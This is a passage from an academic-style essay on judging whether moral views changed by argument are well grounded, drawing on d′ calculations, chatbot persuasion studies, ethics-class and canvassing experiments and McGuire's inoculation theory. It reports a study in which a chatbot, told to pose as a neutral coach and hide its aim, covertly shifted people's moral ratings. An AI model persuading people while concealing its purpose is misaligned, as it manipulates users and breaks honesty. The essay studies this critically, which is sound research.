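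Suppose that learner A yields to 70 per cent of sound objections and 10 per cent of unsound ones. Her d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Learner B yields to 15 per cent of sound objections and 10 per cent of unsound ones, so her d′ is about 0.25. The table adds a closed-minded learner and a credulous one, again with invented figures.

| Learner | Yields to sound objections | Yields to unsound objections | d′ | Survives an unsound objection |
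|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 90% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 0.25 | 90% |
| Closed-minded | 5% | 5% | 0 | 95% |
| Credulous | 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% |

A and B both survive unsound objections 90 per cent of the time, so a tester who uses only unsound objections cannot tell them apart, however many there are. But A survives a sound objection only 30 per cent of the time, while B survives one 85 per cent of the time. Yielding to a sound objection is therefore evidence that a learner is good at telling sound objections from unsound ones, and surviving it is evidence that she is bad at this. A few sound objections are enough to separate A from B. If a learner's reactions to different objections are independent, B has a 44 per cent chance of surviving five sound objections, and A has a chance of about one in 400.

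The closed-minded learner and the credulous one both have a d′ of 0, although one almost never yields and the other nearly always does. They differ in their threshold for yielding, which is mostly what a test of unsound objections measures. Measuring d′ instead captures the failing that Siegel saw in both kinds of student, that their beliefs do not depend on the quality of the reasons. It could also show whether preparing a learner for objections has improved her judgment or only raised her threshold.

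A learner can give up a view only once, so the tester has to count smaller concessions, such as whether the learner drops the particular claim that an objection attacks. Most sound objections require no more than that. If Victor learned that doctors are no more candid with their sickest patients than with anyone else, he should stop using that argument, but he could reasonably keep his view on other grounds. Only a *fatal objection*, one that should make the holder give up the view once she properly understands it, requires more. The objections must also concern the view in question. Callan and Arena define closed-mindedness belief by belief, and someone who calmly weighs objections to her diet may be unable to bear any to her church.

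### Deciding which objections are sound

Calculating d′ requires sorting the objections into sound and unsound, and there is no agreed list of sound moral objections. If a tester sorted them by her own convictions and an opponent reversed all her labels, learner A's score would change from 1.8 to −1.8, even though A's responses were the same.

In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel finds a similar problem with definitions of indoctrination. Many philosophers want criteria that are neutral about content, such as whether students hold their beliefs closed-mindedly. Pavel argues that people cannot apply these criteria without judging the content of the beliefs. People would probably be less suspicious of closed-minded attachment to individual autonomy, for instance, than of closed-minded devotion to a religious doctrine.

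A tester can avoid this difficulty by planting objections that are sound or flawed as a matter of logic or fact. A tester might say to a nurse, "If honesty harmed patients, the ones we told would be distressed. They are distressed, so honesty harms them." This is the fallacy in Hare's example, since dying people have other reasons for distress. The tester might also point out that the nurse says every patient has a right to know, but last week let a daughter decide for a father who was capable of deciding for himself. That objection is sound, because the nurse has contradicted herself and must give something up. For a pair of factual objections, one sound and one flawed, the tester could report a survey of patients' wishes correctly to some nurses and with the percentages reversed to others.

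The sound and unsound planted objections should be equally long, polite and unwelcome, or the learner may sort them by tone. She must also be able to look up the survey. Believing a credible but false report that she can't check is not bad reasoning, and the tester should not mark her down for it. Afterwards the tester has to tell her which objections were false, or she may abandon a good view because of bad information.

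A tester could extend the list by asking both supporters and opponents of the view to label many moral objections as strong or weak, and keeping those they agree on. This would identify weak objections that even opponents find embarrassing, and perhaps a few strong ones that supporters admit are troubling. It would leave out the objections they disagree about, which are often the ones that matter most. For example, if a nurse stands firm after being asked how much a dying man's last hopeful month should weigh against his right to know, neither logic nor a survey can show whether she has judged well or refused to listen.

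A good score on the planted objections may not carry over to the others either. Callan and Arena argue that people protect the beliefs that have become part of who they are. A reversed percentage may not threaten any such belief, so a zealot could readily concede it. Lopez argues that indoctrination often leaves a person's reasoning intact and changes what he will accept as evidence. In his example, set in the world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, someone who is certain that Big Brother speaks the truth can validly infer that anyone who contradicts Big Brother does not. Such a person might spot every planted fallacy, check every survey and score as well as learner A, yet still dismiss the objection that should have changed his mind.

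## Experiments on moral views changed by argument

To find out how often earned and unearned views survive objections, a tester needs people whose views have recently changed and must know what changed them. Several research groups have deliberately changed people's moral views. Most measured persistence by asking again a few weeks later, but few had anyone argue against the new view.

### Two weeks after talking to a chatbot

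In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scene again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to move the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the scenes again.

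The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, citing motives and the pressures of the situation, and for strictness if it was below 5, citing foreseeable harm and the duties of a role. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The researchers had instructed it to act as a neutral coach and never to reveal its aim. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people it pushed in both directions.

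| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The other 21 people had rated none of their four scenes below 5, so the chatbot only pushed them towards leniency. Across all 47 people, the ratings it pushed towards leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 to 6.81. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later changes were too small to be statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted.

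Choosing the direction by the first rating also creates a statistical problem. Someone who rates a scene 8 may just be in a harsh mood and will probably give a lower rating next time, whatever anyone says. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings from people whose chats were unrelated. Those ratings did not move during the five minutes, so the chatbot's arguments probably caused the immediate shift. But two weeks later, these high ratings had fallen too, so some of the remaining leniency may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale.

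Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded to be more lenient did not want noticeably less punishment. This may mean that their new leniency was shallow, although the researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, not punishment.

The experiment did not present participants with the other side during those two weeks. It is good evidence that a five-minute conversation can have a lasting effect on a small group of young adults, but it does not show whether the new ratings would have survived an objection.

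Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found similar persistence in a larger group. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Their 124 participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots and answered again. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from the consequences for everyone's well-being. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each person relied on rules and on consequences. The two groups started out level. After the conversations, the rule-based chatbot's group relied more on rules than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the other group relied more on consequences, by 0.98. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

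Lyu and colleagues infer from this that the participants had internalized the arguments. They reason that people who only say what is expected of them will return to their old answers once the pressure is off. This is a fair reason to doubt that the participants were merely complying. But sincere deference can also last a long time, as with White's boy on the island, who may believe in the seven moons of Uranus for the rest of his life.

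### Reasons and bare recommendations

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate deference from conviction. On their account, a person is convinced when she judges the adviser's reasons for herself, and defers when she believes something simply because the adviser recommended it. She can do both at once. Neither process can be observed directly, so the researchers looked for two signs of deference. People who defer might change their views more when the adviser seems trustworthy, and they should change them as much in response to a bare recommendation as to one with reasons.

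Researchers gave 189 British adults advice on six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Each participant read advice that favoured either the selfish options or the generous ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants then rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who had read generous advice. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more than GPT-4o, at least when the advice was generous, but they did not follow his advice any more closely.

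The next experiment, with 490 people, gave participants a stronger reason to distrust the adviser. They asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half the participants sensible answers and the other half useless ones. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone who asked about lazy teammates. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice about one of two dilemmas. Participants who had received useless answers rated AdviceAI far lower than the others did, but its advice on the dilemma moved them just as much.

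Landes and colleagues then tested whether the reasons in the advice had persuaded these participants. They gave 663 more people advice to take the selfish option and varied only what came with it. One group read good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

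On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), the people who read good reasons and those who read none together moved from an average of about 25 to about 17, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The people who read absurd reasons moved about 7 points toward the generous end, a result the researchers had not predicted and treat with caution. They conclude that people follow moral advice when it "seems good enough" and stop following it when they notice something plainly wrong with it.

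People who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although they had moved no further than people who had read none. A tester who only asked learners why they had changed their minds would have counted too many as convinced.

The conclusion may still be a little too strong. A neutral retelling of the dilemma mentions the extra $100, which is the main reason for disappointing the uncle. Someone who read the bare recommendation could have thought about the money again and changed her mind because of it, not out of deference. The researchers also planned their sample to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect of the reasons. On the other hand, they report that Krügel and colleagues (2026), using a dilemma about sacrificing one person for others, independently found that adding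 a justification to ChatGPT's advice also made it no more persuasive.

All these participants answered straight after reading the advice, by moving a mark along a line, and their answers had no consequences for them. Advice that changes such ratings may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made decisions about donations with real incentives, and their final decisions were much the same whether they had talked to a language model, another person or nobody.

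### Ethics classes and lunch receipts

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer examined what students bought for lunch. Singer, well known for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet expected students who studied the subject to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had earlier found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do, but report eating about as much.

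The study covered 1,143 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, roughly half studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch a short film at home. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

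The researchers also obtained campus receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The drop lasted at least several weeks. Many students were buying slightly less meat, and only one seemed to have become vegetarian.

A second measure showed no effect. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of those who used it in each group bought a vegetarian meal. But two thirds of the vouchers went unused, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

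Something other than Rachels's argument may have changed the students. Every teaching assistant in the meat sections was a vegetarian, and some mentioned it. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had mattered most, the film second, and argument least, while his two co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tested some of these possibilities in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They taught the same article to 730 students, half of whom watched the film in class. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Opinions shifted even among students whose teaching assistant had said he or she was not a vegetarian.

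This time the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. Meat's share of all their purchases fell from 30 to 23 per cent, but it stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students who had taken none of the courses. The share fell from 30 to 21 per cent with the film and from 30 to 25 per cent without it, though the second fall was only just statistically significant.

These results make it less likely that the film or a vegetarian teacher explains the whole effect, but they don't rule out other influences. All the students who answered the second study's questionnaires had studied meat ethics, so some of the rise from 37 to 54 per cent may reflect what they thought the questioner wanted to hear. Classmates mattered too. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the share ranged from 5 per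 cent in one section to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant recalled a student standing up to announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

The charity sections of the first study offer some evidence that the students were not simply deferring to their teachers. Students in these sections read an article in which Singer argues that people should give away what they would have spent on luxuries, and they discussed it in the same format. They ended up slightly less willing to avoid luxury than the students who had studied meat, which is the opposite of what we would expect if students adopted whatever conclusion their teachers assigned. So the students were selective, although they may have been choosing the conclusion that was easier to act on, since skipping a burger is easier than giving up restaurants.

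The students read nothing in defence of eating meat, but the teaching assistants raised objections in class and encouraged debate. In the first study, the students therefore heard the case for eating meat mainly from vegetarians. Nobody returned a month later to challenge the students who had changed their minds.

The effect may also fade without such a challenge. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which 215 economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles either learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health or studied economic inequality. Meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the first group's lunches and dinners, then slowly returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year. The students may have met good objections in the meantime, missed the taste or forgotten the lesson, and receipts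 are not enough to tell which. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that if the effect at Riverside was real, another nudge might reverse it.

### Attack advertisements after a doorstep conversation

One field experiment did expose changed views to an opponent's message. For *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla worked with canvassers in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes. They asked what the voter thought of the law and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked the voter to recall being judged for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Voters in a comparison group talked about recycling instead.

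The 501 voters who came to the door were invited to follow-up surveys, which the researchers presented as unconnected with the visit. Voters who had discussed transgender people felt warmer towards them than the comparison group did, by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer scale, and the difference in attitudes lasted for at least three months. The two groups did not differ in their support for the law in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the six-week survey. In that survey, the groups' support for the law differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

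In the same survey, the researchers showed every voter one of three advertisements that opponents had made to campaign against such laws elsewhere, then asked about the law again. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained between them. By three months, both groups had roughly returned to their levels of support before the advertisement, and the gap was 0.30 points. Elizabeth Paluck, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, thought this was an ingenious test. She reasoned, in remarks quoted in PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*, that a fragile change would have reversed.

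This is close to a survival test, and the objections were fairly independent because the canvassers had not written them. But the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap after the advertisement, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

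The averages also do not show whether individual voters kept their new views, which the survival test requires. Some may have given theirs up entirely while others did not move at all. Both groups lost about the same amount of support after the advertisement, so the conversation had not made people noticeably better at resisting it. Voters who had the conversation remained more supportive because they were more supportive before the advertisement. The advertisement was also short and far from the strongest case against a law, and the canvassers' video may have prepared voters for it.

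Even a clear result would have left open whether the voters had earned their new views. Remembering how it felt to be judged may well be relevant to the moral question. But voters may also have found it hard to disappoint a friendly stranger at the door who asked whether they had changed their minds. The experiment had no group whose views had changed for only one of these reasons, so it gives a single survival rate for a mixture of earned and unearned updates, while the likelihood ratio requires a separate rate for each.

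### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have changed some people's moral views with good reasons and others' without them, then had the same independent objectors challenge both groups. Landes and colleagues found that good reasons and bare recommendations moved participants' views by about the same amount, so an experimenter could begin by using these two methods to produce similar changes in two groups.

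But she could not treat everyone who had read good reasons as having earned the update, because many of them might only have followed the chatbot's recommendation. She could estimate how many had by telling a random part of each group, truthfully, that a coin toss had decided which option the chatbot recommended. People who had deferred would lose their grounds for the new view and ought to move back, while those convinced by the reasons would have no cause to, since the reasons would be as good as before.

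Suppose this check shows that 60 per cent of the updates in the reasons group were earned, along with 10 per cent in the recommendation group, where a few people thought of good reasons for themselves. The experimenter then has objectors challenge everyone else, and 64 per cent of the new views survive in the reasons group and 44 per cent in the recommendation group. If E is the survival rate of earned views and U that of unearned ones, then:

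0.6E + 0.4U = 0.64

0.1E + 0.9U = 0.44

The solution is E = 0.8 and U = 0.4, a likelihood ratio of 2. Dividing 64 by 44 would have given about 1.5 and made the test look weaker than it was. The calculation assumes that earned views survive equally often in both groups, and that unearned views do too. With these invented figures, she would need to challenge about 100 people in each group who had changed their minds to have a good chance of detecting the difference. She would probably have to recruit several hundred volunteers for each group, since most people move only slightly.

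She would also need a group that nobody challenged, because views can fade without any objection, as they may have done at Occidental College. The objectors should sincerely hold the opposing view and not know which group they are talking to. If she gave the objectors both sound and flawed objections, she could measure whether participants can tell the two apart, as well as whether their views persist. The subject should also matter more to participants than the price of a laptop.

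She would still learn little about Martin from such an experiment. It would estimate how often views survive when people took them from a chatbot's recommendation. No ethics committee would let her deprive volunteers of sleep and separate them from their friends, so to study views produced that way she would need people who had been to real retreats. Nobody would have assigned them there at random, and they may have differed from everyone else before they went.

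## Preparing a learner to resist objections

The leader of Martin's retreat may guess that Martin's friends will argue with him when he gets home, and may prepare him for it. *Inoculation theory*, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, explains how such preparation might work. McGuire compared a belief that nobody has attacked to a person who grew up in a germ-free room and looks healthy but has no resistance to infection. A weakened virus can build that person's resistance, and McGuire thought weakened objections could do the same for a belief.

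The full procedure has four steps. The leader first warns Martin that people at home will attack his new view, because people seldom prepare to defend a belief they think is safe. He then raises a weak form of an objection, such as "Someone will tell you that animals eat each other." Next he refutes it by pointing out that male lions also kill cubs fathered by other males, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable for men to kill their stepchildren. Finally, he plays the part of a friend and has Martin practise until the answer comes easily. The objection has to get Martin thinking without changing his mind or, as McGuire wrote, stimulate a person's defences without overcoming them.

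Psychologists have long assumed that warning people about a persuasive message has some effect by itself. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) notes that experimenters usually don't give this warning, partly because they want the message to change as many minds as possible. Health programmes rely on the same assumption when they prepare teenagers for pressure to smoke, drink or have sex. Practice at resisting objections may also make a learner more certain of their view. Tormala and Petty found that people could become more certain after resisting an attack they believed was strong, which gives whoever is preparing the learner a motive to present weak objections as the best their opponents have.

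### Beliefs that nobody had questioned

To test the theory, McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis needed beliefs that their students had never had to defend. They chose health advice, such as the claims that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, reports that at least three quarters of the students they asked gave such statements the top rating on a 15-point scale.

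In their first experiment, published in 1961, McGuire and Papageorgis told students they were taking a test of verbal skills. In one session, the students worked on defences of several beliefs. Some gave only reasons in favour of the belief, while others mentioned objections and refuted them. Two days later, the students read essays attacking the beliefs and rated how far they still held them. Vinson gives the average ratings.

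| What happened | Average belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| No attack and no preparation | 12.62 |
| Attack without preparation | 6.64 |
| Attack after supporting reasons | 7.39 |
| Attack after refuted objections | about 10.3 |

Without preparation, the students went from near-certainty to doubt after a single essay. Seeing objections refuted beforehand prevented about 60 per cent of that loss. Supporting reasons prevented only about an eighth of it, which was not statistically significant. Yet the students given supporting reasons had been the most confident before the attack, with an average of 14.34. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. How sure a learner sounds before a challenge is therefore a poor guide to how well her view will survive it.

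Like people whose moral views are unearned, most of these students probably believed in yearly X-rays because everyone around them did, and their belief gave way much as Mill said unexamined opinions do. A short preparation made it far more durable. But the students may have been more familiar with objections than McGuire supposed. In a pilot study reported in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968), psychology students had five minutes to write arguments against such beliefs. They wrote two or three each, about as many as they wrote against more disputed claims.

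Practice may matter less than the other steps. McGuire and Papageorgis had some students write their own defences and others read ready-made ones. According to Foster, about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one argument or none. Yet Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sixty Years Later* that the writers and readers ended up with similar protection.

Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. They found that students no longer took the old health beliefs for granted, so they kept only one, about the benefits of antibiotics, and added a new one, that it is very important to invest in education. Two to seven days after the preparation, all the students read essays attacking both beliefs. Average belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had seen objections refuted, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons,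 and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing.

The protection was clearest for the belief about education, the closer of the two to a moral view. That belief fell by 1.74 points in the group given refuted objections and by 3.04 points in the group given no preparation. For the belief about antibiotics, the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

The overall effect may be smaller than these losses suggest. Reading about objections seems to have lowered belief slightly before the attack, and students who read about them ended only 0.6 points above those who had read nothing. The researchers also excluded anyone whose belief was below 10 after the preparation, so any students whose belief fell sharply when objections were mentioned would have been dropped before the attack.

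*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined the results of many later experiments, some on much more controversial subjects. Inoculation had an advantage of 0.43 standard deviations over no preparation (41 comparisons, 10,660 people), so the average inoculated person resisted better than about 67 per cent of unprepared people. Its advantage over supporting reasons alone was 0.22 standard deviations (19 comparisons, 2,035 people). These averages exclude McGuire's own experiments because he had not reported enough statistics.

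Banas and Rains also found signs that the protection weakened after about two weeks. A tester who suspects that someone has prepared a learner could therefore wait a few months before challenging her. Waiting would help if the learner had only a single lesson, but much less if a teacher sees her every Sunday.

### Objections the teacher never mentioned

A tester might also try to get around the preparation by raising an objection that the teacher never covered. Papageorgis and McGuire tested this in another experiment from 1961, with a week between the preparation and the attack. The attack reduced average belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among students who had not been prepared, to about 9.25 among those who had seen the same objections refuted, and to 8.70 among those who had seen different ones refuted. The difference between the two prepared groups was not statistically significant. Banas and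 Rains likewise found that refuting different objections protected people about as well as refuting the ones they would later meet.

The leader of Martin's retreat therefore doesn't need to foresee what Martin's friends will say. If he answers the objection about lions and a few other weak ones, Martin may also resist a much better objection, such as that the farm animals he wants to spare would never have lived if people did not eat them.

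The students' ratings of the attacking arguments suggest one reason for this. Vinson reports that unprepared students rated the credibility of these arguments at 53.69 out of 70 on average. Students who had seen refutations of other objections, but not of these arguments, rated it at 46.52.

A learner who finds two objections to a view worthless has some reason to suspect that a third will be worthless too, but only if the first two are a fair sample. A teacher who wants the learner to keep the view will choose worthless objections.

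McGuire also thought that hearing objections makes people look for their own reasons to support the belief. In the same experiment, the prepared students wrote slightly more arguments of their own, and judges rated those arguments slightly better, but both differences could easily have been due to chance. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) provides better evidence from an experiment with 168 students, in which the preparation and the attack were in a single session.

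One of the beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read a refutation of the objections that this would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. They might then read an attack that developed the same two objections, or one arguing that yearly visits would turn people into hypochondriacs and lead them to put off seeing a doctor when they felt ill. Across the experiment's four beliefs, the average belief rating was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack without preparation. After a refutation, it was 12.16 if the attack used the refuted objections but 9.96 if it used new ones, so refutations gave no protection against new objections when the attack followed immediately.

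McGuire suggested that people need a few days to collect their own supporting reasons. The leader can supply those reasons instead. When students received supporting reasons as well as refutations, their ratings stayed at about 11.2 when new objections followed immediately.

Looking for reasons is usually good, but these students had a motive to look on one side only. The refutations they had read weren't necessarily true either. McGuire described the evidence in them as "purportedly" factual, and afterwards told the students that he had prepared the messages for propaganda purposes, without necessarily taking the evidence into account. The attacks were no more trustworthy, so the students who held firm weren't necessarily being unreasonable. Still, the experiments show that a refutation can protect a belief without being correct. McGuire used the same kind of refutation to defend brushing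 one's teeth and yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, which doctors have since stopped recommending.

McGuire doubted that all his results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them may already have looked for supporting reasons, and may prefer not to hear about objections. He also warned against applying the results to attacks by friends or by an authority in the same room. Martin's vegetarianism is controversial, and his friends will be the ones arguing with him. The later experiments that Banas and Rains combined reduce the doubt about controversy somewhat, but a written attack is still a poor substitute for an argument with old friends in person.

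### Better judgment or more suspicion

A prepared learner who resists more objections may have become better at recognising bad ones (a higher d′, in signal detection theory) or only harder to persuade (a higher threshold for yielding). McGuire's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because he did not compare sound attacks with unsound ones. Misinformation researchers have compared true and false news, but they have disagreed about how inoculation affects people's judgment of it.

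Inoculation against misinformation often takes the form of a game. In *Bad News*, players learn how people spread false stories by pretending to do it themselves. Suppose that Ana rejects 60 of 100 fake headlines and 20 of 100 true ones before playing, and 75 of the fake ones and 35 of the true ones afterwards. Her d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes fake headlines from true ones, is about 1.1 both times, so she has only become more suspicious of headlines in general. A researcher who looked only at the fake headlines would wrongly conclude that the game had worked.

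Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, found roughly this pattern when they reanalysed five studies of such games. Players called more news false, true and fake news alike, and became no better at telling the two apart. The researchers plotted how much fake news and how much true news people reject at every level of suspicion. Someone who only becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, while someone whose judgment improves moves to a better curve, where she rejects more fake news without wrongly rejecting more true news.

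Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them generally more suspicious or more credulous. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier analysis and points out that trained people did better at every level of suspicion.

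The analysis by Simchon and colleagues uses much more data, so it is probably the better guide to the average effect. Some of the games behind that average may still only make people suspicious, and a recent review, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, notes that researchers still disagree. The details of the training seem to matter, since Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players became better at telling true from false when the games included exercises with feedback. Feedback can show players when they have rejected something true, which a teacher who only wants them to resist objections has no reason to tell them.

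The dispute shows that researchers can measure whether preparation has improved people's judgment or only their resistance. If Simchon and colleagues are right, preparation need not make people suspicious of everything, so someone running the survival test can't assume that a prepared learner has stopped listening.

But judging headlines is different from judging moral objections. Researchers can check whether a headline is true, while people who disagree about eating meat will often disagree about which objections to it are sound. The participants also have little to lose if they wrongly call a headline fake, whereas Martin may have to admit, if he accepts a good objection, that he gave up his old diet and friends for nothing.

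Fransen and colleagues point out that games and similar lessons train people to recognise manipulative techniques, whereas McGuire's inoculation strengthens a particular belief that a person already holds. Training in manipulative techniques might help Martin notice what the retreat leader is doing to him, but the leader would give him the kind of lesson that strengthens a belief. The evidence that games improve discrimination therefore does little to show that McGuire's method does so.

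Manipulative techniques also don't correspond neatly to bad moral arguments. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional language may be right to ignore a headline about a miracle cure, but she would be wrong to ignore a herder who weeps as he explains that her rule would take away his family's only food, because his distress is part of what she needs to know.

### What preparation does to the likelihood ratio

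In the earlier calculation, 80 per cent of earned views and 40 per cent of unearned views survived a challenge, so the likelihood ratio was 2. Survival raised the probability that a view was earned from 0.5 to 0.67. Now suppose that teachers prepare the learners with unearned views, so that 75 per cent of those views survive, while the rate for earned views stays at 80 per cent. The ratio falls to about 1.07, and the probability that a surviving view was earned falls to 0.52.

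Preparing the learner makes the challenge almost worthless as a test, but an observer who doesn't know about the preparation will still put the probability that the update was earned at 0.67 after a pass. A failure used to lower that probability to 0.25, and now lowers it only to 0.44.

An increase from 40 to 75 per cent is larger than we should expect from a typical experiment. If people's resistance follows a bell curve, the average effect that Banas and Rains found would raise survival from 40 to about 57 per cent. Reaching 75 per cent would take an effect more than twice as large. But preparation in these experiments was often a single essay, while the leader of a retreat has days alone with Martin.

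Preparing everyone might seem fairer. Suppose the same strong preparation also helps people with earned views, so that about 96 per cent of their views survive. The table compares the possibilities, each starting from a probability of 0.5.

| Preparation | Earned views that survive | Unearned views that survive | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a surviving view was earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
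| None | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Average effect, unearned views only | 80% | 57% | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| Strong effect, unearned views only | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Strong effect, all views | 96% | 75% | 1.28 | 0.56 |

Preparing every learner restores little of the test's value, because most earned views survived without preparation and few were left to save. The tester would do better to make the challenge harder, so that fewer unearned views survive because of preparation. Longer or more numerous objections won't make it harder if the learner has stopped giving any of them much weight.

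### Teaching answers and immunising

Counting preparation against a learner may seem strange, since learning to answer objections is a large part of what people go to school for. A law student learns what the other side will argue, and a medical student learns what to tell a patient who has read that vaccines are dangerous. Mill thought that nobody knows an opinion properly until they can answer the case against it. If a teacher's help disqualified a learner, hardly any educated person could pass the survival test, and it would favor people who had never thought about the matter.

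Experiments make the objection harder to dismiss, because good teaching can produce the same resistance as inoculation. Vinson describes a study by Lumsdaine and Janis (1953), which found that people who had heard both sides of a question resisted later propaganda better than people who had heard only one. Most of us would want a teacher to present both sides. So we can't tell from a learner's resistance whether someone has educated or immunised her.

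Fransen and colleagues recommend inoculation for subjects such as vaccination and climate change, where they want to protect correct beliefs from misinformation. They hope it will make people better informed and "resistant to all kinds of future attack messages". These aims can conflict, because some future objection may be right and a well-informed person should not resist it. Doctors sometimes withdraw a vaccine after finding an unexpected side effect, and a person who had learned to resist every criticism of vaccines would be slow to accept the withdrawal.

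Three criteria can help separate teaching from preparation that spoils the test: the teacher states the objection accurately, the refutation works, and the learner remains open to cases nobody has answered.

An accurate statement of an objection is one that a thoughtful opponent would accept as her own. Suppose a teacher wants to prepare her class for the objection that people need meat to stay healthy. She could tell them, "People will say you'll drop dead without steak." Or she could tell them that plants don't reliably provide vitamin B12, that some people find it hard to get enough iron without meat, and that a badly planned diet can harm a child. If she puts the objection this strongly, some of the class may agree with it. Inoculation is supposed to avoid that risk by keeping the objection weak, so a teacher's willingness to take that risk is a good sign.

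A refutation works if it gives someone who doesn't already share the conclusion a good reason to drop the objection or give it less weight. An opponent can repeat her point about vitamin B12 unchanged after hearing "Do I look dead to you?", even if the reply gets a laugh. A teacher answers at least part of her case by telling the class that supplements provide the vitamin and describing what doctors have found about the health of vegetarians. The facts must also be true, which McGuire's experiments did not require. A teacher who makes an honest mistake should correct it when someone points it out, whereas White's indoctrinator, who deflects a pupil with a specious argument, doesn't want to.

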